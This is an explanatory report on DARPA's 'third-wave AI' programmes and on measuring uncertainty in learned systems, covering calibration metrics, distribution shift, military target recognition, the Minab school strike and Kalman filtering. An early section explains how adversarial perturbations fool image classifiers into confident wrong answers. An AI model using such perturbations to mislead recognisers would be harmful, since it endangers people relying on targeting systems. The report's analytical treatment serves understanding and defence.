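# DARPA's third-wave AI and the measurement of uncertainty in learned systems

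## The three waves of AI and what it means to measure uncertainty

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency of the US Department of Defense, uses the term "third-wave AI" for a kind of artificial intelligence it wants to see built. DARPA describes the first wave as rules that experts wrote by hand and the second as programs that learn statistical patterns from data. Third-wave systems would form explanatory models of the world and adapt to situations their training never covered.

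Some of the work DARPA has funded under this heading concerns a narrower problem. A learned system may be right 90 times in 100, but a pilot or an analyst who cannot tell which 10 answers are wrong has trouble using the other 90. One remedy is to have the system give an uncertainty estimate with each answer. Statisticians have ways of checking whether those estimates can be trusted.

### Launchbury's three waves

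John Launchbury, a computer scientist who became director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office in 2015, described the three waves of AI in a talk whose text Technica Curiosa published as *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*. He called the first wave "handcrafted knowledge". Experts write down what they know about a field as rules, and a computer works out what follows from them in a particular case. His examples include chess programs, logistics planners and the tax software TurboTax. These programs reason well within their field, but they cannot learn and are poor at making sense of the outside world.

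DARPA ran into that limit in 2004, when it challenged builders of self-driving cars to cover about 150 miles of desert in California and Nevada. No car got further than eight miles, and Launchbury blamed the failures on vision systems that could not tell a distant shadow from a rock. A year later, five cars finished. Launchbury said the big change was that the teams had started using machine learning and probabilistic ways of handling information.

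Launchbury explained the second wave, statistical learning, with a picture from geometry. In it, every possible photograph is a point in a space with a great many dimensions. Photographs of one face form a clump, photographs of another face form a second clump, and the two are tangled together. A neural network is a stack of calculations, perhaps twenty layers deep, and each layer stretches and squashes the space a little until the clumps separate. The calculations start out random. Training compares the network's answer with the right one, adjusts the calculations slightly, and repeats this 50,000 or 100,000 times. The result is a set of boundaries between clumps. A photograph that belongs to no clump still falls on one side or the other of each boundary, so it still gets a label.

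Launchbury called such systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". They usually do well but occasionally produce something bizarre. For example, one system captioned a picture "A young boy is holding a baseball bat", which he said no human would have written. He also described a photograph of a panda to which an engineer had added a faint pattern, worked out from the network's own calculations. The picture looked unchanged to people, but the network now labelled it a gibbon with 99% certainty.

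The panda example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), who also explained why the trick works. The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. Suppose someone shifts every pixel value by a tiny amount, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Each shift is invisible, but they all push the score the same way, so the score changes by the size of the shift times the average size of a weight times the number of pixel values. For the panda, the shift was 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. With 150,000 pixel values and an average weight size of 0.01 (figures chosen for illustration), the score moves by 10.5, enough to take a simple two-way classifier from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in the other. Goodfellow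 and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to fail in the same way.

They measured confidence as well as accuracy. On altered images of handwritten digits, one network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They then trained a network of the same kind on both altered and clean images, and its error rate on altered images fell to 17.9%. Its average confidence on the ones it still got wrong was 81.4%, so the training reduced errors far more than it reduced confidence in wrong answers. These images are worst cases, built deliberately with knowledge of the network, and the results don't show how often ordinary photographs cause the same trouble. They do show that a network can assign 99% confidence to a wrong answer about something a child would get right.

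Launchbury's third wave, "contextual adaptation", was meant to produce systems that could explain their decisions and learn from very few examples. A second-wave classifier that labels a picture "cat" can give only one reason, which is that "cat" had the highest probability. Launchbury wanted a system that could point to the ears, the paws and the fur. To illustrate learning from few examples, he described a program for reading handwriting that contains a model of how a hand moves across the page. When shown a new character, the program works out which sequence of strokes would best account for it, and it needs only one or two training examples of each character. He added that there was "a whole lot of work to be done".

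Uncertainty plays a surprisingly small part in DARPA's descriptions of the three waves. In *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides from her time as DARPA's director, Prabhakar lists strengths and weaknesses for each wave, and "poor handling of uncertainty" appears only under the first. She faults the second for having no contextual capability and little ability to reason. For the third she lists explanatory models, learning and reasoning in new situations, and natural communication between machines and people. The nearest thing to uncertainty there is a line on a slide about explainable AI, in which an imagined user says "I know when it will succeed/fail". Peter Highnam, DARPA's deputy director, summarized the waves in his own slides as "describe", "recognize" and "explain" (Highnam, 2018). He marked the last as "emerging" and did not mention uncertainty.

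Prabhakar's slides also list ensembles and Bayesian belief networks among the algorithms behind the second wave. Researchers now use methods from both families to estimate a neural network's uncertainty, so DARPA's own classification places tools for measuring uncertainty in the second wave. Measuring uncertainty was only one of several aims of the third-wave work. "Third wave" is DARPA's label for a research agenda, not a standard scientific category, and there is no agreed test for whether a system belongs to it.

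### The campaign, the funding route and the programmes

Press reports have mixed up the names. AI Next is the campaign, which DARPA (2018) announced in September 2018 in *DARPA Announces $2 Billion Campaign to Develop Next Wave of AI Technologies*. It was to invest more than $2 billion over several years in new and existing programmes, about 50 of them according to DARPA's historical timeline. Its aims included vetting security clearances in a week, robustness, resistance to attack, lower power consumption and common-sense reasoning. Uncertainty is not listed as an aim, but it fits best under "robustness and reliability". Two of DARPA's criticisms of second-wave systems also relate to it. DARPA criticised their "limited performance guarantees" in the announcement and described their failure modes as "poorly understood" on its *AI Next Campaign* page.

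DARPA launched AI Exploration, a way of funding research quickly, two months before the AI Next campaign and then made it part of the campaign. According to DARPA's *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts* (2018), the agency publishes a topic, gets researchers started within three months, and expects them to establish within 18 months whether the idea is feasible. DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2019) divides each project into a feasibility study of three to nine months and an optional proof of concept of nine to fifteen months, and caps the combined award at $1 million. A later edition, listed by HigherGov, keeps the same cap. One full award is therefore about a two-thousandth of the AI Next budget, so no single project should be expected to prove much.

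The named programmes sit under or beside these two. Enabling Confidence, which tries to carry sensor uncertainty through a neural network, is an AI Exploration project. Defense One's *DARPA's '3rd Wave' AI Aims to Compute Uncertainty Along with Accuracy* (2022) presented AI Exploration as new, four years after its launch, and attributed Enabling Confidence's aim to the whole programme. A reader of that headline could easily conclude that third-wave AI means computing uncertainty. Competency-Aware Machine Learning was a programme in its own right. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants AI to Tell You When It's Dumb* (2019) described it as a four-year effort ending in tests on Defense Department platforms, and mentioned the $2 billion separately as the agency's wider spending on the third wave.

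DARPA now lists AI Next as complete. Its successor, AI Forward, began with two workshops in the summer of 2023. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* still spoke of pushing "beyond second-wave machine learning techniques", so the agency did not then think it had reached the third wave. In a March 2024 interview, CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), Matt Turek, deputy director of the office that Launchbury once ran, described the goal as "AI that we can bet our lives on". He named better ways of evaluating AI systems for critical decisions as one of the most important problems in the field. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a major announcement that introduces a joint programme with the National Science Foundation, no longer uses the wave vocabulary. It groups its research challenges under interpretability, control and adversarial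 robustness, but its call for AI that is "more reliable and predictable in high-stakes settings" still reflects Launchbury's complaint.

### Confidence and calibration

A classifier usually outputs a label and a confidence, which is the probability it assigns to that label being correct. The same computation produces both, and nothing in it guarantees that the confidence is accurate. Ideally, the confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the classifier is right. For example, 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be correct. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts 82 measures of how far a system falls short of this. Research on calibration goes back three-quarters of a century, but about ten new measures have appeared each year recently.

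Calibration is a property of groups of answers. Lane considers a single case with a confidence of 0.7. The figure is off by 0.3 if the event occurs and by 0.7 if it does not, and only a confidence of exactly 0 or 1 could have avoided an error. But if seven out of ten such cases come out right, the system is perfectly calibrated on them. Calibration therefore does not fix the fault Launchbury complained of, because each individual answer is as unreliable as before. It does give the user a sound idea of how many answers in a batch will fail, which is less than one might want but much more useful than a wrong label of "gibbon" given with 99% confidence.

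The most common measure is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, works out the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it. In the notation of *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference* (2025), slightly simplified:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

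Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence.

A detector that picks out vehicles in aerial images might make 100 detections at a confidence of 0.9, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 for the first group and zero for the second. Each group holds half the detections, so the expected calibration error is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10.

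That 0.10 leaves out things an operator would want to know. All of the error is in the high-confidence detections, which people are most ready to act on. Someone who takes the 0.9 at face value expects ten false detections in a hundred and gets thirty. The measure also ignores the sign of the gap, so a detector that stated 0.5 and was right 70% of the time would get the same penalty for underconfidence. Errors can also cancel within a bin. If detections at 0.8 are right 95% of the time by day and 65% at night, a test with equal numbers of each shows perfect calibration. Lane describes a diagram meant to reveal this cancellation, but it needs access to the input features, which some systems do not supply.

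Most published figures concern only the top answer. A system may be right to give "tank" a probability of 0.9 but badly wrong in how it divides the other 0.1 between "truck" and "school bus". Lane notes that this error could matter in safety-critical work, where an unlikely outcome may be the one with severe consequences.

### The Brier score, and why calibration is not enough

The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that each answer is right and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

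Suppose two systems are each right 80% of the time, so they get the same result on a test of accuracy alone. One always outputs a confidence of 0.80. It is off by 0.20 when it is right and by 0.80 when it is wrong, and averaging the squares of these errors gives a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The other always outputs 0.99. Its right answers add almost nothing to its score, but each wrong one has a squared error of about 0.98, which gives it a worse score of about 0.196.

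*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) gives a formula that shows where the difference comes from. It splits the mean squared error, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the Brier score, into three parts:

score = variance of the outcome − sharpness + lack of calibration

The variance depends only on the outcomes, and for something that happens 80% of the time it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Sharpness measures how far the stated probabilities separate the cases that turn out well from those that turn out badly. Both systems have a sharpness of zero because each always outputs the same number. The lack of calibration is zero for the system at 0.80. For the system at 0.99, it is the square of the gap between 0.99 and 0.80, or 0.19² = 0.0361. Adding this to the variance of 0.16 gives the 0.196 found above.

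The system that always outputs 0.80 is therefore perfectly calibrated, but it does not help anyone decide which answers to check. It repeats the base rate, the overall share of answers that are correct. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) makes the same point with a classifier that always returns 0.5 for two equally common classes.

Another system is also right 80% of the time, but it assigns a confidence of 0.95 to half of its cases and 0.65 to the other half. Both figures match how often it is right in those cases.

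| What the system outputs | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.99 | 80% | 0.19 | 0.196 |
| Always 0.80 | 80% | 0 | 0.160 |
| 0.95 on half the cases, 0.65 on the other half | 80% | 0 | 0.1375 |

The bottom two systems have the same expected calibration error, but the one that separates its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones has a better Brier score. An operator would prefer it too, because they could pass the 0.65 cases to a person and act on the rest, which are right 95% of the time. Declining to answer or handing a case over when uncertainty is too high is called abstention. The other system assigns 0.80 to every case, so any threshold would accept all of them or none.

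Theorists have found worse problems with the expected calibration error. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) considers a predictor that assigns a probability of one half to each of two equally common inputs, one of which is never a target while the other always is. This predictor is perfectly calibrated. If it lowers the first probability slightly and raises the second slightly, each input becomes its own group and the error jumps from zero to almost 0.5, even though the predictions have barely changed and have, if anything, improved.

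A predictor can also lower its calibration error by withholding what it knows. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) describes a predictor that outputs only the base rate and gets a lower calibration error than one that outputs the true probabilities. This can happen when forecasts are split into groups with few cases each. Suppose 100 forecasts each give the true probability, and each is a slightly different value between 0.4 and 0.6. If every distinct value counts as a group, each group holds a single case, which either happens or doesn't, so the measured error is about 0.5. A predictor that gave 0.5 all 100 times would have one large group and an error of around 0.04, from chance alone. Sorting forecasts into bins reduces the effect but doesn't remove it, and the paper finds the same weakness in every earlier calibration measure. A low calibration error therefore means little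 without the accuracy and a measure, such as the Brier score, that rewards distinguishing between cases.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A confidence of 0.5 can have different causes. A distant vehicle may cover only four pixels of a thermal image, too few to tell a tank from a truck. Or the image may be sharp but show a type of vehicle that was not in the training data. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric. It comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data would not remove it. The second kind, epistemic uncertainty, comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more or better data could reduce it.

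A single probability cannot show whether uncertainty is aleatoric, caused by randomness or noise in the data, or epistemic, caused by a lack of knowledge. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) observe that the statistical tradition long treated uncertainty as almost a synonym for probability, and that safety requirements in practical applications have made the distinction pressing. It matters because the remedies differ. If a classifier is unsure about a distant vehicle because the vehicle fills only four pixels, another ten thousand four-pixel images will not help. If it is unsure because it has rarely seen that type of vehicle, a few hundred pictures of the type may be enough.

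The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Adding a radar beside the thermal camera may remove uncertainty that no amount of training data could. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues more generally that what counts as reducible depends heavily on how one defines knowledge, and links the dispute to the old one among statisticians over whether probability is a frequency or a degree of belief. "Aleatoric" is best read as "irreducible given these sensors and this kind of input."

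"Epistemic" also tends to be used more narrowly than it is defined. *Machine Learning* (2025), which compares physicists' usage with that of machine-learning researchers, finds that the latter usually mean uncertainty about the model's parameters after training, which more training data would reduce. But a network trained on a million summer photographs may have very little uncertainty of this kind and still be useless in snow.

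### When the data change

Snow is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it encounters in use. An input of a kind absent from the training data, such as the unfamiliar vehicle, is called out-of-distribution. Designers of any military system should expect distribution shift. Steven Walker, DARPA's director when AI Next began, said in the DARPA announcement that the training of current machines "must cover every eventuality", which he called costly and ultimately impossible.

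Every measure described above is an average over a particular collection of cases, and shift changes the collection. Sometimes this does little harm. Suppose the system that sorts its cases into 0.95 and 0.65 is used in the field, where 80% of cases are of the harder sort. Accuracy drops from 80% to 71%, but average confidence drops with it, and the 0.95 and 0.65 figures remain accurate. The operator can see that more cases are doubtful. Shift is dangerous when it changes the relation between what the sensor records and what is there. If snow covers the outlines that the network relied on and other shapes now resemble them, the cases marked 0.95 might be right only 70% of the time, even though the confidence figures look exactly as they did in testing.

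The panda is an extreme example, because natural photographs almost never contain the added pattern. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural data but exposed as a fake at points where such data are rare. Researchers disagree about how fundamental the problem is. Lane cites work that blames overconfidence far from the training data on rectified linear units, a component of most modern networks. He also cites a study in which some recent models, especially those without the convolutions common in image recognition, were among the best calibrated. An operator cannot learn from either finding how reliable a confidence score of 0.95 is in a particular place in winter. Someone has to collect cases there, establish the right answers and count how often the system's predictions at that score are correct, which a newly arrived force has usually had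 no chance to do.

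## The Air Force target recogniser that was confident and wrong

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described how an experimental target-recognition program performed on data unlike its training data. The program had learned from one sensor's angled views of a single surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that Simpson put its accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent", but was more worried that it had been "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

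The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so Defense One understated the change when it called it a subtle tweak. Without tests that vary the three separately, nobody can tell which caused the failure.

The only evidence is an official's spoken remark, and the Air Force does not appear to have published a test report or a sample size. If the program got 5 of 20 answers right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. Even 49% is far below 90%, so a small sample alone would not explain the gap. The bigger problem is that both figures are ambiguous. An accuracy of 25% could mean that three-quarters of the objects the program marked as missiles were something else, or that it missed three-quarters of the missiles. The 90% figure could mean that its average confidence was 0.9, or that it reported high confidence in nine cases out of ten. Air Force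 Times later overstated the result, writing in 2026 that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", although Defense One had described only a test.

If the average confidence was 0.9, the expected calibration error was at least 0.65. If every answer had a confidence of 0.9, the Brier score was 0.61. A program that always gave 0.5, and so offered no information, would have scored 0.25.

Simpson said this was not the algorithm's fault, because "we fed it the wrong training data". The training data explains the wrong answers but only partly explains the confidence, since nothing in an ordinary classifier's training makes it less confident when the view changes. Training on overhead pictures might have fixed this failure, but the program would still have been vulnerable to other changes, such as snow or an unfamiliar launcher. DARPA's SAIL-ON programme funded methods for detecting such unfamiliar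 inputs.

### What misplaced confidence costs

A small calculation shows why Simpson was right to worry more about the confidence than the accuracy. Suppose that acting on a wrong identification carries a loss of 5 units, an analyst's review carries a loss of 1, and the analyst is always right. If the program is right with probability p, accepting its answer has an expected loss of 5 × (1 − p). This is less than the loss from a review only when p is above 0.8.

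At a reported confidence of 0.9, the expected loss from accepting is 0.5, so the system accepts. But if the program is right only 25% of the time, the true expected loss is 5 × 0.75 = 3.75, nearly four times the loss from asking the analyst.

| Recogniser | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Decision | Cost per 100 detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as designed | 90% | 0.90 | Accept | 50 |
| Fails, and its confidence falls too | 25% | 0.25 | Review | 100 |
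| Fails, and its confidence stays high | 25% | 0.90 | Accept | 375 |

The loss of accuracy alone raises the cost from 50 to 100, because the analyst now has to do all the work. The misplaced confidence adds another 275.

These costs are invented, and the result depends on them. The general rule is to accept when

p > 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of a mistake)

Overconfidence of the kind Simpson described changes the decision only when this threshold falls between 0.25 and 0.9, which happens when a mistake is between about 1.3 and 10 times as bad as having to do a review. If mistakes are less serious than that, accepting the recogniser's answer makes sense even at 25% accuracy. If they are more serious, a confidence of 0.9 is too low to act on, and the case goes to the analyst anyway.

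Analysts make mistakes too. The best-known comparison of human and machine accuracy comes from Project Maven, the Pentagon's main effort to bring AI into warfare, which began in 2017. In April 2024 Nordot carried figures from a Bloomberg report: soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. Air Force Times, citing the same report, gives Maven's accuracy as below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These numbers were published almost two years before the war with Iran began, though some articles from 2026 present them as results from that war. No newer official figure seems to be public.

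With an analyst who is right 84% of the time, the expected loss from a review is 1.8, made up of 1 for the work and 0.16 × 5 = 0.8 for the mistakes that get through. The threshold for accepting the program's answer drops from 0.8 to 0.64. A system that is right 60% of the time falls just below that, so reviewing everything would be better on average.

Suppose the 60% accuracy is an average over equal numbers of clear images, which the system gets right 90% of the time, and murky ones, which it gets right 30% of the time. If its confidence reflects the difference, the operator can accept the clear cases at an average cost of 0.5 each and send the rest to an analyst at 1.8. The average cost is then 1.15, against 1.8 for reviewing everything and 2.0 for accepting everything. The system's accuracy is the same in all three cases, so the saving comes entirely from identifying which answers are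 likely to be wrong. The published Maven figures don't show whether the system's confidence could do this.

### Scarce images and an enemy who hides

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator whose work Defense One cites, calls an algorithm brittle when it "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions". Developers of driverless cars deal with brittleness by collecting more data. They can photograph pedestrians and streetlights from any angle, but Chinese and Russian surface-to-air missiles are harder to photograph. An army may have vast amounts of overhead imagery and almost none from other viewpoints, because nobody needed those views on the battlefield. Developers increasingly supply the missing views with synthetic images generated from real ones.

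Scarcity also makes the confidence hard to check. If a program gets 18 out of 20 test images right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anything from 68% to 99%, a range that extends well below and above the 0.8 threshold. Synthetic test images can narrow the range, but only for accuracy on synthetic images.

Unlike snow, an enemy changes the data on purpose, with camouflage, decoys or false signals. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because "they are all still camouflaged". The altered panda showed that someone who knows a network well can make it give wrong answers with high confidence. If an opponent discovered that a certain arrangement of netting made a recogniser label a launcher as a lorry with 0.95 confidence, they would have every reason to use it on all their launchers,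 and a calibration test from before the war would then be out of date.

Some mistakes are also much worse than others. Confusing two models of launcher may not matter much, but mistaking a bus for a launcher may kill everyone on board, and mistaking a launcher for a bus leaves the launcher free to fire. If a mistake would be 100 times as bad as having to review the label, the threshold for accepting the label without review is 0.99. An operator who sees only the top label and its confidence cannot choose a sensible threshold, because it depends on what else the object might be.

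### When plans arrive faster than people can check them

A threshold of 0.99 rejects a recogniser's output at 0.9 confidence, but it assumes that an analyst is free to review the case. When hundreds of cases are waiting, each review delays the others, and some targets move away in the meantime. If the delay raises the penalty for a review from 1 to 20, the threshold falls to 0.8 and the overconfident recogniser passes again.

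In the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment in the summer of 2025, seven teams had two weeks to build software that matches aircraft and weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that the software produced 10 plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in 16 minutes, which made the software about 400 times faster per plan. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather.

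The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), was more positive. It described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and said that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% of 6,000 solutions are valid and a person needs one minute to check each, checking them all takes 100 hours and finds 1,800 invalid ones. At 90%, only 600 are invalid, but finding them still takes 100 hours because nobody knows in advance which they are.

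The next experiment, DASH-3, had much better results. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force public-affairs article, that 97% of the plans from the best tools were viable and tactically valid. Human planners took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. The human plans in DASH-2 were probably flawed too, which may explain how the software could match human accuracy and still make the mistakes Claude described. The 97% covers only the best tools, though, and the simulation did not fully include weather. Staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. This omission is important because the software had made mistakes involving clouds in DASH-2. Neither official account reports whether the tools attached a confidence to each plan.

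### What US policy requires

US policy on autonomous weapons rests on Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, according to a March primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026). The updated directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), sets guidelines meant to make failures less likely and less harmful. It requires rigorous verification and realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended must stop or ask the operator for further input.

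The rule about stopping is a form of abstention, but the directive doesn't require a weapon to report a calibrated confidence or meet a minimum accuracy. It leaves much to the people in charge. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) explains that commanders and operators must use these weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the weapons' safety rules. Enemy deception doesn't excuse a failure, and the 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure.

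A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in July. The deadline fell on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

Software that recommends targets to people fits awkwardly under a directive about weapons. CSIS notes that treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system would require a new definition. The Pentagon revised its separate doctrine on targeting in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine as envisaging "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the cost calculation,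 such a system accepts its own output by default, and a person has to notice a mistake in time to stop it. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. Its account of the Pentagon's internal inquiry comes from officials who spoke anonymously. The inquiry's report remains unpublished, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that senior officials intended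 to withhold it until after the elections.

The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, 2026) describes satellite images from 2013 that show a single compound and images from 2016 that show a fence and a separate entrance for the school. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its replacement is years late. The site was entered into Maven under its old classification, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day.

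The database entry for the school was wrong, and none of these accounts describes an image recogniser mistaking the building for something else. A recogniser's confidence does not cover errors in the database, so a perfectly calibrated program could match the building to its entry with a confidence of 0.95 even though the building was a school.

If 2% of the sites in a database changed their use each year and nobody updated the entries, about 13% of the entries would be wrong after seven years, the age The Decoder gives for the imagery in this case. If the recogniser's confidence in a match were 0.95, the chance that the match was right and the entry still true would be 0.95 × 0.87, or about 0.83. The 2% is made up, and nobody seems to have measured the real rate. Without that rate, or at least the date when someone last checked the entry, no calculation on the image can account for the chance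 that the entry is out of date. Maven also contains Anthropic's language model Claude, which Air Force Times says ranks targets by strategic importance, but such a ranking doesn't establish whether the entry is still true either.

Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies.

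People also had much less chance to catch the error. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target. Some of the human failures consisted of trusting the software to do a job that nobody had established it could do. These later findings complicate what former military officials told Semafor in March, that humans rather than AI were to blame.

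### The case for better data and human review

Many people who build or command these systems would focus on something other than uncertainty estimates. Simpson blamed bad training data, and more varied pictures can improve both a system's answers and its confidence estimates. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-management programmes, favours narrow uses. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he argued that operators can second-guess a system when they have "a fairly good intuition" about what its results should look like. Ryan Tseng of the defence company Shield AI wants to separate complex AI from an aircraft's flight controls, which limits the harm its errors can do whether or not it detects them. Matviyuk's company always leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

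The Minab case supports much of this. A current database, or one person with the time and authority to look at recent pictures, could have helped more than any probability attached to an image. But officials could not say whether the usual civilian-harm checks would have led anyone to question the site.

The alternatives run short in the same conditions where armed forces want AI. Pictures of the enemy's newest equipment are scarce, and nobody can judge 6,000 plans an hour by intuition. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. At an hour per target, the one remaining member of Central Command's civilian-harm team would have needed more than 125 eight-hour days to review them.

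Someone therefore has to choose which cases to check first. A good estimate of uncertainty would help if operators used it sensibly, and DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme later studied whether they do. A bad estimate makes the choice worse. An analyst who checked the least confident answers first would have left the answers from Simpson's recogniser until last.

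## Enabling Confidence: passing sensor uncertainty through a neural network

An analyst can question a reported confidence of 0.9, but in many military systems one program passes its output directly to another, which uses whatever uncertainty figure it receives. In June 2022 DARPA opened a project on this problem, Enabling Confidence, under Bryan Jacobs of its Microsystems Technology Office. Jacobs said in Nextgov's *Pentagon Calls for New Ideas in 'Third Wave' of AI Evolution* that machine-learning algorithms "do not currently fit well into the modern statistical processing paradigm".

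A chain of calculations turns raw sensor readings into, for example, the path of an incoming fighter jet. Each step passes on an estimate and a covariance matrix. The diagonal of the matrix holds the variance of each quantity, which is its average squared error if the errors average to zero. The other entries show how the errors of each pair of quantities vary together. A neural network normally supplies no such matrix. It may supply something labelled a probability, but in the 2023 slides *Enabling Confidence in AI*, Jacobs called these figures "notional" because nothing ties them to the underlying distribution.

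Intelligence Community News' *DARPA posts EC AIE opportunity* reproduced the project's two research questions. The first was whether a statistical model of a network's output can faithfully reflect the covariance of noise from the sensors and the environment without excessive computation. The second was whether learned components with this ability can be stacked to improve accuracy, and combined with conventional estimators such as the Kalman filter to reduce errors.

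AI Exploration's usual $1 million cap applied to each award. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers interested in artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, the money was to cover two nine-month phases. In the first phase, researchers had to generate output covariances for a realistic system and check them by experiment. In the second, they had to generate the covariances ten times faster and show that linking a network to a conventional estimator lowered the error in a real estimation task.

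### How a Kalman filter uses variances

A Kalman filter estimates something that changes over time, such as an aircraft's position. It keeps a current estimate and a variance for that estimate. At each step it predicts the next position and increases the variance to allow for movements it cannot predict. When a measurement arrives, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards it. That fraction is the Kalman gain:

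gain = variance of prediction ÷ (variance of prediction + variance of measurement)

The variance of the new estimate is (1 − gain) times the variance of the prediction. When there are several quantities, matrices replace the single numbers. If the variances are correct and the errors are independent, no other weighting of the prediction and the measurement gives a smaller average squared error.

Suppose a radar has given an aircraft's distance with a variance of 4, and a neural network then estimates the same distance from camera images. The network reports a variance of 1, but its true variance is 9. The filter gives the network a weight of 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8 and reports a combined variance of 0.8. The true variance is

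0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 9 = 5.92

Adding the second sensor has made the estimate worse than the radar alone, although the filter calculates a variance one-fifth of the radar's. If the network had output a variance of 9, the filter would have given the second sensor a weight of only 0.31, and the combined variance would have been 2.77, lower than that of either sensor.

| Variance the network reports (true value 9) | Network's weight | Variance the filter reports | True variance |
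|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 5.92 |
| 2.5 | 0.62 | 1.54 | 4.00 |
| 9 | 0.31 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| 36 | 0.10 | 3.60 | 3.33 |

Overstating the network's variance does much less harm here than understating it. If the network reports four times its true variance, combining it with the radar still gives a better estimate than the radar alone, which has a variance of 4. If it reports a variance below 2.5, the combined estimate is worse than the radar's.

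A standard Kalman filter will not detect the mistake, because it calculates its variance from the variances it receives, not from the readings. In this example, the average squared difference between the radar and network readings would be 13, while the variances given to the filter imply 5. The filter would still report a variance of 0.8 unless an engineer had added a way to monitor that difference.

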